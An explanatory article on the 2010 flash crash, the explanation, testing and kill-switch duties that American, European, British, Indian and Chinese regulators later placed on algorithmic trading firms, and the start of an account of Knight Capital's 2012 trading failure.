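# What regulators learned from demanding explanations of algorithmic trading systems

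## What happened on 6 May 2010, and why was it hard to explain?

In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. It was at the centre of the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and recovered almost as fast, while some individual shares briefly traded for a penny. The American authorities took almost five months to describe what had happened, and economists still disagree about the causes. The crash prompted much of the regulation that the United States and Europe introduced over the following years. This included explanation duties, which required trading firms to document their algorithms, test them, describe them on request and vouch for the controls around them. Regulators also required limits and off-switches, which work whether or not anyone understands the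 algorithm behind an order.

### Orders, order books and brakes

An exchange keeps an order book for each product it trades, listing the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who places a limit order sets the worst price they will accept, and the order waits in the book until someone meets it. A market order trades at whatever price is available in the book at that moment. Depth, or more loosely liquidity, is the quantity waiting near the current price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the small gap between the two prices. They expect to hold what they buy for seconds or minutes, so they soon become less willing to buy from someone who keeps selling.

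Suppose the order book for a stock contains the buy orders in the table below, and a trader sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Shares bought from the seller |
|---|---|---|
| $30.00 | 100 | 100 |
| $29.99 | 200 | 200 |
| $29.95 | 300 | 300 |
| $29.50 | 400 | 400 |
| $0.01 | 500 | 0 |

The seller receives $29.78 a share on average, and the last trade takes place less than 2% below the first. The next person to send a market order sells at one cent, even though nothing about the company has changed, because the only bid left in the order book is a stub quote. A market maker posts a stub quote only to satisfy a formal duty to quote a price, and never expects to trade at a price so far from the market.

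For this reason, large investors rarely send a whole order at once. They give the full amount, called the parent order, to an execution algorithm, which splits it into many small child orders and sends them to the exchange over minutes or hours so that new buyers have time to arrive. Most investors also cannot send orders directly to an exchange. They go through a broker that has this ability, called market access, and some brokers let clients' own algorithms trade through it.

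Firms and exchanges can limit or stop trading in several ways. A pre-trade control automatically checks an order before it leaves the firm, for example against a cap on its price, size or value. These controls can be soft blocks, which the trader can override, or hard blocks, which the trader cannot. A kill switch immediately cancels a firm's open orders and stops new ones. A circuit breaker is a trading halt that the exchange imposes on everyone when prices move too far too fast.

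### The crash, step by step

The standard account is a report published on 30 September 2010 by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues of the futures market on 6 May, reprints the report's central passages. All times below are US Eastern.

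Bad news about European government debt had already unsettled investors on 6 May, prices were swinging, and buy orders were dwindling. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published by CFTC and SEC staff on 18 May 2010, described early trading as a "significant, but not extraordinary, down day".

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and it trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company gave the whole order to an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. WatersTechnology pointed out in *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* that the company could instead have arranged one large block trade,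 left the work to a broker or managed the selling by hand. According to the staffs' September report, the same company had made a comparable sale within the previous year, using manual trading and algorithms that did take price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

At first the market absorbed the selling. The buyers were high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds), slower intermediaries, investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has different prices in two places. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. This carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the stock market.

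The high-frequency traders did not want to keep the contracts they had bought, so as other buyers grew scarce, they began selling to one another. The staffs compared the result to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The selling algorithm set its pace by trading volume, so this churning had the same effect on it as real demand. Suppose it sells 90 contracts in a minute and the buyer keeps them. Volume is 90, and 9% of that is about 8 contracts to sell in the next minute. If the same 90 contracts change hands ten times, volume is 900 and the algorithm sells 81 in the next minute. Real markets include other traders, but the direction of the effect is the same. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) traced this loop between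 hot-potato volume and the pace of the sale. The instruction was meant to keep the seller small relative to the market, but it made the algorithm sell faster as the market became less able to absorb the sales.

By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME called Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. Stop orders turn into sell orders once the price falls to a set level, so they can trigger one another. Stop Logic halts trading when the next batch would push the E-mini more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened trading with an auction. Buyers came back, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to rise. The algorithm kept selling during the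 recovery and placed its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier average pace.

The worst prices in individual shares came after the futures had started to recover. Many market makers had withdrawn, and sell orders, including stop orders from ordinary savers, used up the other bids and reached the stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Some of the safeguards may have made matters worse. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in shares that moved sharply, while other exchanges continued at normal speed. In May the staffs reported two opposed views, that the slowdown gave buyers time to return and that it diverted sellers to venues with even fewer buyers. By 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was close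 to its level before the fall, and most shares had recovered too.

### Why the report took almost five months

Twelve days after the crash, the agencies had six working hypotheses but had not identified the cause. They had found no sign of a mistyped "fat finger" order, hacking or terrorism, but would not rule them out. Their staffs wrote that markets traded in microseconds, while the collection of data about them was "neither standardized nor fully automated".

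The CFTC had the easier job because every E-mini trade happens on one exchange, whose records identify the buying and selling accounts. By early July, CFTC staff had a second-by-second picture of the full order book. The SEC had to cover thousands of shares, each trading on several exchanges and private venues. Its 2012 Federal Register document describes what went wrong.

The trading records were split across separate systems. Each exchange kept its own audit trail, a time-stamped record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that investigators use to reconstruct events, and each chose its own contents and format. The largest audit trail outside the exchanges belonged to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and it left out trading on the exchanges and the market makers' own orders. Audit trails recorded the broker that handled an order but not the customer behind it. A separate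 system held customer names, but it covered only completed trades and gave their date without the time. The same customer could also appear under different names at different brokers.

SEC staff tried to rebuild the order books from these sources and failed because they could not reliably remove duplicate orders and could not put events from different sources into the right sequence. The decisive moves that day took seconds, so an error in sequence could make an effect appear to come before its cause. The staff turned instead to order-book data from four exchanges, which held more than 5.3 billion records. Testing even a small change of method on this data took significant computer time. They finished after nearly five months with an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders.

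That work showed that buyers' orders dried up in the E-mini before they did in SPY and in the shares of the S&P 500, so the trouble spread from futures to shares. Until the reconstruction was complete, nobody could show which market had gone first. By then the SEC had proposed a single record across all exchanges, in the Federal Register's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), but such a record covers only what traders' computers did. Regulators would still have to ask the firm that runs a program why it sent an order and what it would have done at a different price.

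### Rival explanations

The seller and the exchange both objected to the attention on the 75,000 contracts. The press identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which denied that its trades had been disruptive, as FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The CME called the orders legitimate hedging. In a response reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said they made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume of 5.7 million contracts, and under 9% of volume during the sale.

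Those percentages are correct, but volume is a poor measure here because it counts the same contract every time it changes hands. A better measure is how much the buyers were prepared to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues measured this for the intermediaries, using account-level records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They identified accounts that traded heavily but never built up large positions, and divided them into a small group of very active High Frequency Traders and a larger group of Market Makers. Over the four days, the combined net holdings of both groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The sale of 75,000 contracts was more than twelve times that. On this evidence, the sale could plausibly have caused the crash without any bad news, which is what several economic models of limited market-making capacity predict.

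The same paper found that, second by second, the relation between the High Frequency Traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the calm days before it, while the Market Makers' pattern changed. The fast traders' normal behaviour was still part of the problem, because they tended to buy just before prices rose, often taking the last orders at a price before it moved. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. This is compatible with their behaviour staying the same, since the same strategy can do more harm in a thinner market. The paper does not independently confirm the official account, because the agencies' staffs had drawn on a preliminary version of the paper.

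David Easley and two co-authors looked for the cause earlier in the day. They argued that order flow had become "toxic", meaning that market makers were increasingly trading against people who knew something they did not, and so were losing money and had reason to leave. Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers, and averages the imbalance over n buckets:

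VPIN = Σ |buys − sells| / (n × V)

A bucket of 100 contracts with 50 bought and 50 sold adds nothing to the sum, while one with 90 sold and 10 bought has an imbalance of 0.8. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high VPIN readings in the hours before the crash. If they were right, liquidity was already falling when the big sale began, and the market could absorb little more selling. The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated VPIN and disagreed. They found that it reached its record high after the crash, and that trading volume accounted for most of its apparent power to predict turbulence. The CFTC's staff saw directly in the order book that depth was eroding for most of the day, so that finding does not depend on VPIN, but it is disputed whether anyone could have read the erosion as a warning.

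Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize the links between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that an arbitrageur who buys from a large seller in one market and resells elsewhere normally connects that seller to buyers in other markets. When the arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in his own market. In their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen use the price gap between markets to measure this connection, and they find that the gap widened before the steep fall. The fund company sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the link had failed, according to INSEAD Knowledge, and E-mini prices recovered more slowly than SPY's. This seems to conflict with the official account, in which normal arbitrage spread the damage, but the two could both be true at different minutes of the same afternoon. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive",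 and evidence from a single crash could hardly be stronger.

Menkveld and Yueshen also had the seller's own orders, which helped with a narrower dispute. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that the algorithm never sent an order that would trade immediately against a waiting buyer. If Nanex was right, the official account would be hard to defend, because a seller who only waits in the book cannot use up the buy orders there. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately.

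In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. The official report on the crash had not mentioned him. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, by placing large orders he meant to cancel so that other traders would expect heavy selling. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his program kept close to $200 million of such orders in the E-mini book for over two hours. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in November 2016.

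His guilt does not prove that he caused the crash. According to the CFTC's complaint, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used it on many other days without causing a crash. *CAT Needed Now More Than Ever*, published by WatersTechnology, noted that exhaustive studies had found no evidence that he was the sole cause. A large false sell order may still have frightened off buyers shortly before they were needed, but that effect is hard to measure. Records of completed trades, like those that Kirilenko and colleagues used, do not help, because a successful spoof order is never executed.

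Few people now dispute the sequence: the market was nervous, a very large sale went ahead with little regard to price, depth in the E-mini collapsed, the fall spread to shares, and the recovery began with the pause. The disagreement is over how much each contributed, including whether the sale alone could have caused the crash and whether the fall would have been shallower without the fast traders or without Sarao. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the afternoon with one algorithm removed, and they did not have the specifications of the algorithms that were trading. "There was no one culprit," CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*, and that still looks like the safest summary.

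### What regulators wanted afterwards

Regulators came away with two needs, and the first was to know what trading algorithms do. In May 2010 the CFTC's staff put high-frequency and algorithmic trading, along with market access, on their list for further study. The most important fact about the fund company's program was that it aimed to sell 9% of volume, whatever the price. The authorities learned this simple rule only by investigating afterwards. Knowing the rule would not have been enough by itself, since it became dangerous only in combination with what other firms' programs did with the contracts. But someone who knew it beforehand could have asked what would happen if volume rose while buyers were disappearing.

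Regulators also needed a way to stop algorithms. The CME's safeguard paused trading for five seconds without using any information about who was selling or why, and that was long enough for buyers to return. No comparable halt covered individual shares across all the exchanges, and within weeks the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks.

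## What must a trading firm document, test and explain?

After the crash, regulators demanded five things from trading firms, all loosely called explanations. For the fund company's selling program of 6 May 2010, a description of the design would have included the rule that it sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. Evidence of testing would have shown how the program behaved in trial runs, perhaps on a simulated day with heavy volume and few buyers. A description of the controls would have listed its limits, such as a cap on the size of each order, and the people who could stop it. Records of activity would have contained every order it sent, with the time. Finally, a named person would have approved its use or certified that its controls were adequate.

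A firm can supply some of these without the others. A broker can describe its order limits fully without knowing how a client's algorithm makes decisions. Good records show what an algorithm did, but not the rule it followed. A signature doesn't explain the algorithm, but it gives the person signing a reason to learn about it.

American law relies mainly on the Market Access Rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with market access. The European Union regulates trading firms through MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, in force since January 2018. Article 17 of MiFID II sets out the basic duties, and a regulation called RTS 6 adds the details. Britain kept RTS 6 after Brexit, and it is listed as *MiFID RTS 6* in the Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that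 supervises banks and the largest investment firms, has added its own expectations.

| What the firm supplies | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the design | No standing duty | On request (MiFID II, Article 17(2)); a document for each algorithm (PRA) |
| Evidence of testing | FINRA guidance | RTS 6, Articles 5 to 8 and 10 |
| Description of the controls | Market Access Rule, paragraph (b) | On request (Article 17(2)); an inventory of controls (PRA) |
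| Records of activity | Audit trails of exchanges and brokers | Change logs and order records (RTS 6, Articles 5 and 28) |
| A named person | Chief executive's certificate (paragraph (e)); registration of developers (FINRA) | Approval of each deployment (RTS 6, Article 5); a responsible senior manager (PRA) |

### American rules: the broker's controls

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It was mainly worried about brokers that let clients trade under the broker's name without first checking their orders. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders much as an exchange does), whether the orders are the broker's own or a client's.

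*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) sets out the duties. Paragraph (b) requires the broker to set up and document a system of risk controls and supervisory procedures, and to keep a written description of the controls among its books and records. Under paragraph (c), the controls must reject orders that would take a client or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. They must also block orders that would break a rule that must be met before an order is entered, keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems, and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade. Paragraph (d) requires the broker to control these checks itself rather than rely on the client's own limits, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks that it may hand to a client that is also a registered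 broker.

Under paragraph (e), at least once a year, the broker must conduct and document a review of how well its controls work, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with paragraphs (b) and (c) and that the review took place. FINRA's guidance page *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certificate. The broker keeps the certificate in its own files, and the rule does not require it to send the certificate to the SEC. Because paragraphs (b) and (c) require controls to be "reasonably designed", a chief executive can truthfully certify controls that failed during the year.

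The Market Access Rule does not contain the word "algorithm". A broker can comply fully by checking each client's orders against limits, without knowing how the client's program chooses them. This suits the rule's purpose, which FINRA's *Market Access* summarises as keeping a broker's access from endangering its own finances, other firms and the wider financial system. It also makes the rule workable, because brokers don't have to persuade clients to reveal profitable strategies. But a program like the fund company's, which sent many small orders at current market prices, could pass such checks without anyone learning about the 9% rule. The Market Access Rule would not have covered that sale anyway, because the CFTC regulates futures. The CFTC later proposed a rule giving its staff access to firms' source code, but abandoned it.

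In the United States, Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading systems to test their technology, plan for failures and report serious outages to the SEC. It does not cover firms that only send orders. FINRA's Notice 15-09, issued in 2015, suggested how brokers should assess the risks of their algorithms, manage code changes, test before launch and keep compliance staff in contact with developers. The notice is guidance on supervision and does not require firms to file anything.

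FINRA's Notice 16-21 announced a rule requiring people to register as securities traders if they are mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work day to day. The rule gave FINRA authority over individual developers, who had previously counted as technical staff. Registration involves an examination, which tests developers' knowledge of trading rules but gives FINRA no description of anything they have built.

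### European rules: a description on request

The European Commission's first draft of MiFID II, published in October 2011, went well beyond American law. It would have required every firm engaged in algorithmic trading to send its national regulator a description of its strategies, limits, controls and tests at least once a year. The British government commissioned Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, to assess the proposal. Cliff (2011) warned in *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems* that the requirement might prove "ineffective, unworkable, or both".

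His first difficulty was with the word "description", because people can describe a program on three levels. A computational description states what the program computes, an algorithmic description gives the steps, and an implementation description covers the code, the software libraries and sometimes the chips it depends on. For the fund company's program, the computational description is the 9% rule. The algorithmic description would include how the program measured the last minute's volume and divided the next batch into child orders.

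Cliff argued that a regulator would need all three levels, because errors arise between them and a firm's own account shows only what the firm believes it is running. His paper accidentally provides an example. It describes two ways of averaging n numbers. Algorithm A divides each number by n and then adds the results, while Algorithm B adds the numbers and then divides the total by n. The paper's two code samples are both labelled Algorithm A but carry out Algorithm B. The average is the same, but a regulator who read only the label would have been wrong about what the computer did. Still, Cliff's standard looks too strict for many purposes, since one sentence at the computational level was enough to expose the weakness in the fund company's program.

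Cliff had a stronger argument when he asked what regulators would do with the documents. The cheapest way to comply would be for firms to copy their internal paperwork and for the regulator to put it on a shelf, which he considered "of no value whatsoever". Yearly filing would also be easy to evade. A firm could describe one algorithm on 1 January, replace it with a second on 2 January, then switch to a third on 31 December and describe that one the next day. The regulator would never hear of the second algorithm, which had traded for almost the entire year. If firms had to report every change instead, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle, especially once algorithms began adjusting themselves to events.

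Even perfect descriptions of individual algorithms would not show how they behave together, which was the main problem on 6 May. Cliff thought a regulator would have to simulate the whole market to foresee that, including its human traders, much as a weather service simulates the atmosphere. He estimated that this would cost close to €1 billion a year across the EU, a very rough figure based largely on the budget of Britain's Meteorological Office, which was over £150 million a year. He advised deleting the clause and thinking of something else.

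The legislators kept the clause in the final Article 17(2) of MiFID II but dropped the yearly filing. Firms that engage in algorithmic trading must notify their home regulator and the regulator of any exchange they trade on as members. The home regulator may then demand a description of the nature of a firm's strategies and details of its parameters or limits, main controls and tests. It can demand these regularly or just once, and can ask for further information at any time. Firms must keep records good enough for the regulator to check their compliance.

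In Cliff's terms, the law moved from "push", where firms send descriptions unprompted, to "pull", where the regulator requests them when it needs them. Pull avoids the flood of paper and makes it harder for a firm to plan around a filing date. But the regulator starts with only a list of firms that use algorithms, and has to decide whose algorithms to ask about. Cliff also doubted that pull would be enough after a crash, because the authorities might need descriptions of every system in the market to understand any one of them. The article also leaves his question about levels open, because it refers only to the "nature" of a strategy, which a firm could describe in a sentence or a manual.

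### Explanations inside the firm

RTS 6 deals mostly with explanations that one part of a firm must give another. Its official text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to set out who is accountable for algorithms and how they approve new ones and updates (Article 1). They must separate the trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Under Article 3, risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the people running the algorithms.

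The regulation does not define "a general understanding". It presumably means that a compliance officer could state the 9% rule in plain words and recognise trading that did not fit it, even if they could not read the code. The preamble sets a higher standard for the firm as a whole, which should gain "a full understanding" of its systems and algorithms, including software bought from others, through its yearly self-assessment. Article 4 makes the firm fully responsible for bought software and requires it to have the knowledge and documents to meet that responsibility, so it cannot argue in its defence that only the vendor knows how a program works.

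Article 5 requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update before it goes live. This duty does not cover algorithms that choose what to buy but do not lead to the execution of orders. The firm must also record every material change to its trading software, with the date, the nature of the change, and the names of the people who made and approved it. This record can be very useful after an accident, because investigators usually want to know first what was different that day. Several articles also prescribe tests, including a yearly stress test at twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months.

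The self-assessment in Article 9 is the most elaborate explanation that RTS 6 requires. Each year the firm must evaluate its algorithms and strategies, its arrangements for approving them, its plans for keeping the business running in a crisis, and its overall compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff. If the firm has an internal audit function, that function checks the report, and senior management then approves it. The firm must fix any deficiencies described in the report. Article 9 does not require the firm to send the report to the regulator, so the regulator has to ask for it.

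An annex lists 35 criteria for judging the nature, scale and complexity of a firm's business, including the number of strategies running in parallel, the inputs the algorithms rely on and the number of offices. Article 9 calls for an analysis of "compliance" with these criteria, which makes little sense because a criterion such as the number of offices is not a requirement that a firm can meet. The EU's markets regulator explained in its 2026 guidance that firms should take the criteria into account but need not comply with them. It also told firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and record whether they consider themselves compliant with each relevant article. A report in that form is easier to check against the law than a general essay about good governance.

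### Labels and inventories

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a trading firm to have a kill switch and to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. The people operating the switch do not need to know how an algorithm works, but if they cannot identify its orders, they can stop it only by stopping all of the firm's trading.

Germany had introduced labels for this purpose before MiFID II. Its 2013 high-frequency trading law required traders on German exchanges to mark orders generated by algorithms and identify the algorithm used, and the exchanges began using the labels in 2014. The EU then adopted the idea. Under Article 28 of RTS 6, firms using high-frequency techniques must record each order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. One field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision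 within the firm, using a national identity number for a person and a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm. The time field allows precision to a millionth of a second.

Cliff objected that early drafts of the reporting rules treated algorithms as though they were responsible for trades in the same way as human traders. Nobody can fine a rogue program, he argued, because it "cares not for its liberty". Still, labelling each algorithm's orders lets an investigator pick them out of a day's records, even if the firm runs hundreds of algorithms, and then ask the firm about that one. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II / MiFIR series*, EU regulators originally proposed that fast traders' records should also identify the person in charge of each algorithm and describe what it does. In the final format, the record of the decision to trade contains a code instead of a description,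 so a reader needs a second document to learn what the code stands for.

The UK has the clearest rule about that second document. In supervisory statement SS5/18, in effect since June 2018, the PRA (2018) expects each firm to keep "a single and comprehensive inventory of algorithms". Each entry gives the algorithm's unique identifier, a short overview, its owner, the date of approval, the products and desks it is approved for, any restrictions, and a link to fuller documentation. A second inventory does the same for risk controls, and includes each control's current setting and who is allowed to change it. Firms must also document every algorithm's strategy in terms its overseers can follow, map the trading system, and write down the procedure for using the kill switch. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review all this at least once a year, and the PRA can see it on request.

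The PRA reviewed firms between November 2014 and March 2017 and found that their governance frameworks did not cover all of their algorithmic trading, as the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2018) reported when the PRA consulted on the statement. An inventory addresses that finding, because a firm cannot test, limit or explain an algorithm it does not know it has. Mondaq's legal note on the proposals, *UK financial regulators respond to the rise of the robots*, listed the single inventory among several points where Britain went beyond the minimum in MiFID II. The statement also covers trading that MiFID II does not regulate, such as spot foreign exchange, the immediate exchange of one currency for another. It also requires firms to name a senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and include that duty in the manager's formal statement of responsibilities.

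### One strategy or thousands?

To make an inventory of algorithms, someone must decide where one ends and the next begins. The PRA left each firm to define "algorithm" in its written policy. MiFID II defined algorithmic trading but did not define a strategy. Even so, Article 17(2) lets regulators demand descriptions of strategies, and RTS 6 requires firms to test them.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, tried to fill the gap in February 2026, eight years after the rules took effect. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* is guidance for national regulators and does not bind firms. The briefing defines an algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules" that sets "one or more parameters of a trading order" without a person deciding. A strategy is a "set of decision logic", carried out by one or more algorithms,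 that on its own "pursues a defined trading objective" such as market making or arbitrage. A strategy must produce trading behaviour that an outsider can observe, and supervisors must be able to test it and distinguish it from other strategies.

ESMA wanted a common definition because firms could count their strategies so differently. Some might treat many products and exchanges as one strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. Suppose a firm makes markets in 40 shares on five exchanges, with ten groups of settings for different market conditions. It could report one strategy, or 40, or 200 (one for each share on each exchange), or 2,000. If it reports one, the description has to be so general that it would fit almost any market maker, and a regulator who notices strange orders in one share cannot connect them to anything specific in it. If it reports 2,000, the regulator receives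 a mass of nearly identical files, and the firm may have to retest every strategy whenever it changes code they share.

A shorter list of algorithms is commercially convenient. Trading Technologies, which sells trading software, explains in its *MiFID II Guide for the TT Platform* that customers can adjust many of its automated tools in numerous ways. The company groups the variants to simplify the list of tools that need registering, and argues that the tests of each "Algo" can then cover its whole range of functions. That argument is reasonable if the tests do cover the whole range. Under the PRA's rule, however, any variation of an algorithm, such as a version for another region, counts as a new one and needs its own tests and approval.

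ESMA's definitions narrow the disagreement but do not end it. Ten groups of settings that produce the same visible pattern of orders should probably not count as ten strategies, because a supervisor could not tell them apart. But ESMA also accepts that a trading objective may be specific to certain products, exchanges or market conditions, and the firm in the example could cite that to defend almost any of its totals. National regulators will have to settle the matter case by case, though they now share the same definitions.

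The briefing is firmer about what counts as algorithmic trading. ESMA includes any trading in which a computer chose the price, size or timing of an order, even if a trader has to approve each order before it is sent. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided the order that follows is not itself algorithmic. A router that only picks the exchange is also excluded, but one that also decides how to divide the order is included.

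As an algorithm changes, its old tests and descriptions eventually stop applying. ESMA calls a change material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Examples include new pricing logic, use in a new market, a different alert threshold and a new supplier of market data. Changing the data supplier can be material even if the firm has not changed the algorithm itself. Firms must record, date and approve each material change and test again. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. In 2018, the PRA had already told firms not to break a significant change into small pieces that each receive a lighter review.

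### Newer designs in India and China

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) classifies trading algorithms by whether users can see their logic. Its circular *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) covers algorithms that ordinary investors use through their brokers, often after buying them from an outside provider. An algorithm is a "white box" if users can see, understand and replicate its logic, and a "black box" if they can't see or replicate it. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that the report exists. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report.

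SEBI classifies an algorithm by what the customer can see, so one that its author fully understands but keeps secret is still a black box. SEBI allows this secrecy but requires paperwork and professional registration. Under the circular, the provider keeps the research report and gives the exchange only a confirmation. This protects the trade secret, but an empty report could go unnoticed until somebody asks to read it.

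Other parts of the Indian system do not depend on the logic. The exchange must approve each algorithm and any later change to it, and gives each algorithm an identifier that all its orders carry. The exchange must also be able to stop a single algorithm's orders with a kill switch. Investors who write their own programs must register them only if the programs send orders faster than a set rate. The provider acts as the broker's agent, so the broker is responsible for the provider and must handle customers' complaints.

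These rules were due to apply from August 2025, but brokers and vendors needed more time to change their systems, so SEBI first moved the date to October. In a circular that September, SEBI (2025) set interim deadlines, barred brokers that missed them from taking on new retail clients for this kind of trading from January 2026, and made the framework apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026. In November 2026 the National Stock Exchange tightened its rules on static IP addresses for retail algorithmic traders, as Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported. SEBI requires these fixed internet addresses so that brokers can trace orders to the provider and the investor behind them.

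China requires investors to report to their broker, or to the exchange if they are members, and receive confirmation before they start programme trading, the Chinese term for trading by computer program. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's provisions took effect in October 2024, and the stock exchanges' detailed rules followed in July 2025. The report covers the account, the size and source of the money, any borrowing, the type and main content of the strategy, and the software and its developer. Investors must also report significant changes. High-frequency traders have to supply more, including the location of their servers, a test report and an emergency plan. The exchanges identify these traders by thresholds of 300 orders and cancellations a second or 20,000 a day from one account.

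This is close to the push model that Cliff criticised, although a form recording a strategy's type and main content is far easier to process than the complete descriptions he had in mind. The Chinese authorities can know that a program exists, who owns it and roughly what it is for before it sends its first order, whereas a European regulator knows that a firm uses algorithms but has to request those other details.

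## What did the failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup show?

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its computers kept trading shares after they had already filled customers' orders. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London tried to sell $58 million of European shares and created an order for $444 billion instead. Regulators' published accounts of both failures are detailed enough to trace each one step by step and consider which explanation duty applied and whether it would have helped. The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year when it failed. Citigroup faced much more extensive duties under Britain's versions of MiFID II and RTS 6 and the PRA's expectations.

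### The missed server at Knight

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its SMARS router received parent orders from other parts of the firm and split them into child orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the accident to Power Peg, an old function of this router.

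Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the code once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the parent order was filled. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the code sent child orders for 100 at a time, it would keep sending orders after the fifth trade until somebody intervened.

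In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle ordinary investors' orders from 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe as long as Knight deleted the Power Peg code from every server. Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

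No American rule required Knight to describe the router's design to a regulator. If one had, Knight would probably have described the new program, and the description would have been accurate for only seven of the eight servers. Cliff had warned a year earlier that a firm's account of its system could differ from the code it was running.

Testing and checking look more promising. According to the SEC, a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg had lost its counter, and a simple double-check in 2012 could have found the missed server. The Market Access Rule does not mention software installation, but the SEC treated such checks as part of the controls that paragraph (b) requires. The double-check is the more convincing remedy, because comparing eight servers requires no guess about what might go wrong, whereas Knight had little reason in 2005 to test a function it had abandoned two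 years before. Staff could have seen what was new that morning from a log of changes, like the one RTS 6 now requires, but the log would probably have listed all eight servers as updated, since nobody at Knight knew one had been missed.

### Forty-five minutes without a stop

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of staff. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the exchange opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read them. The emails pointed fairly accurately to the fault, but nobody used them, either before or after the market opened.

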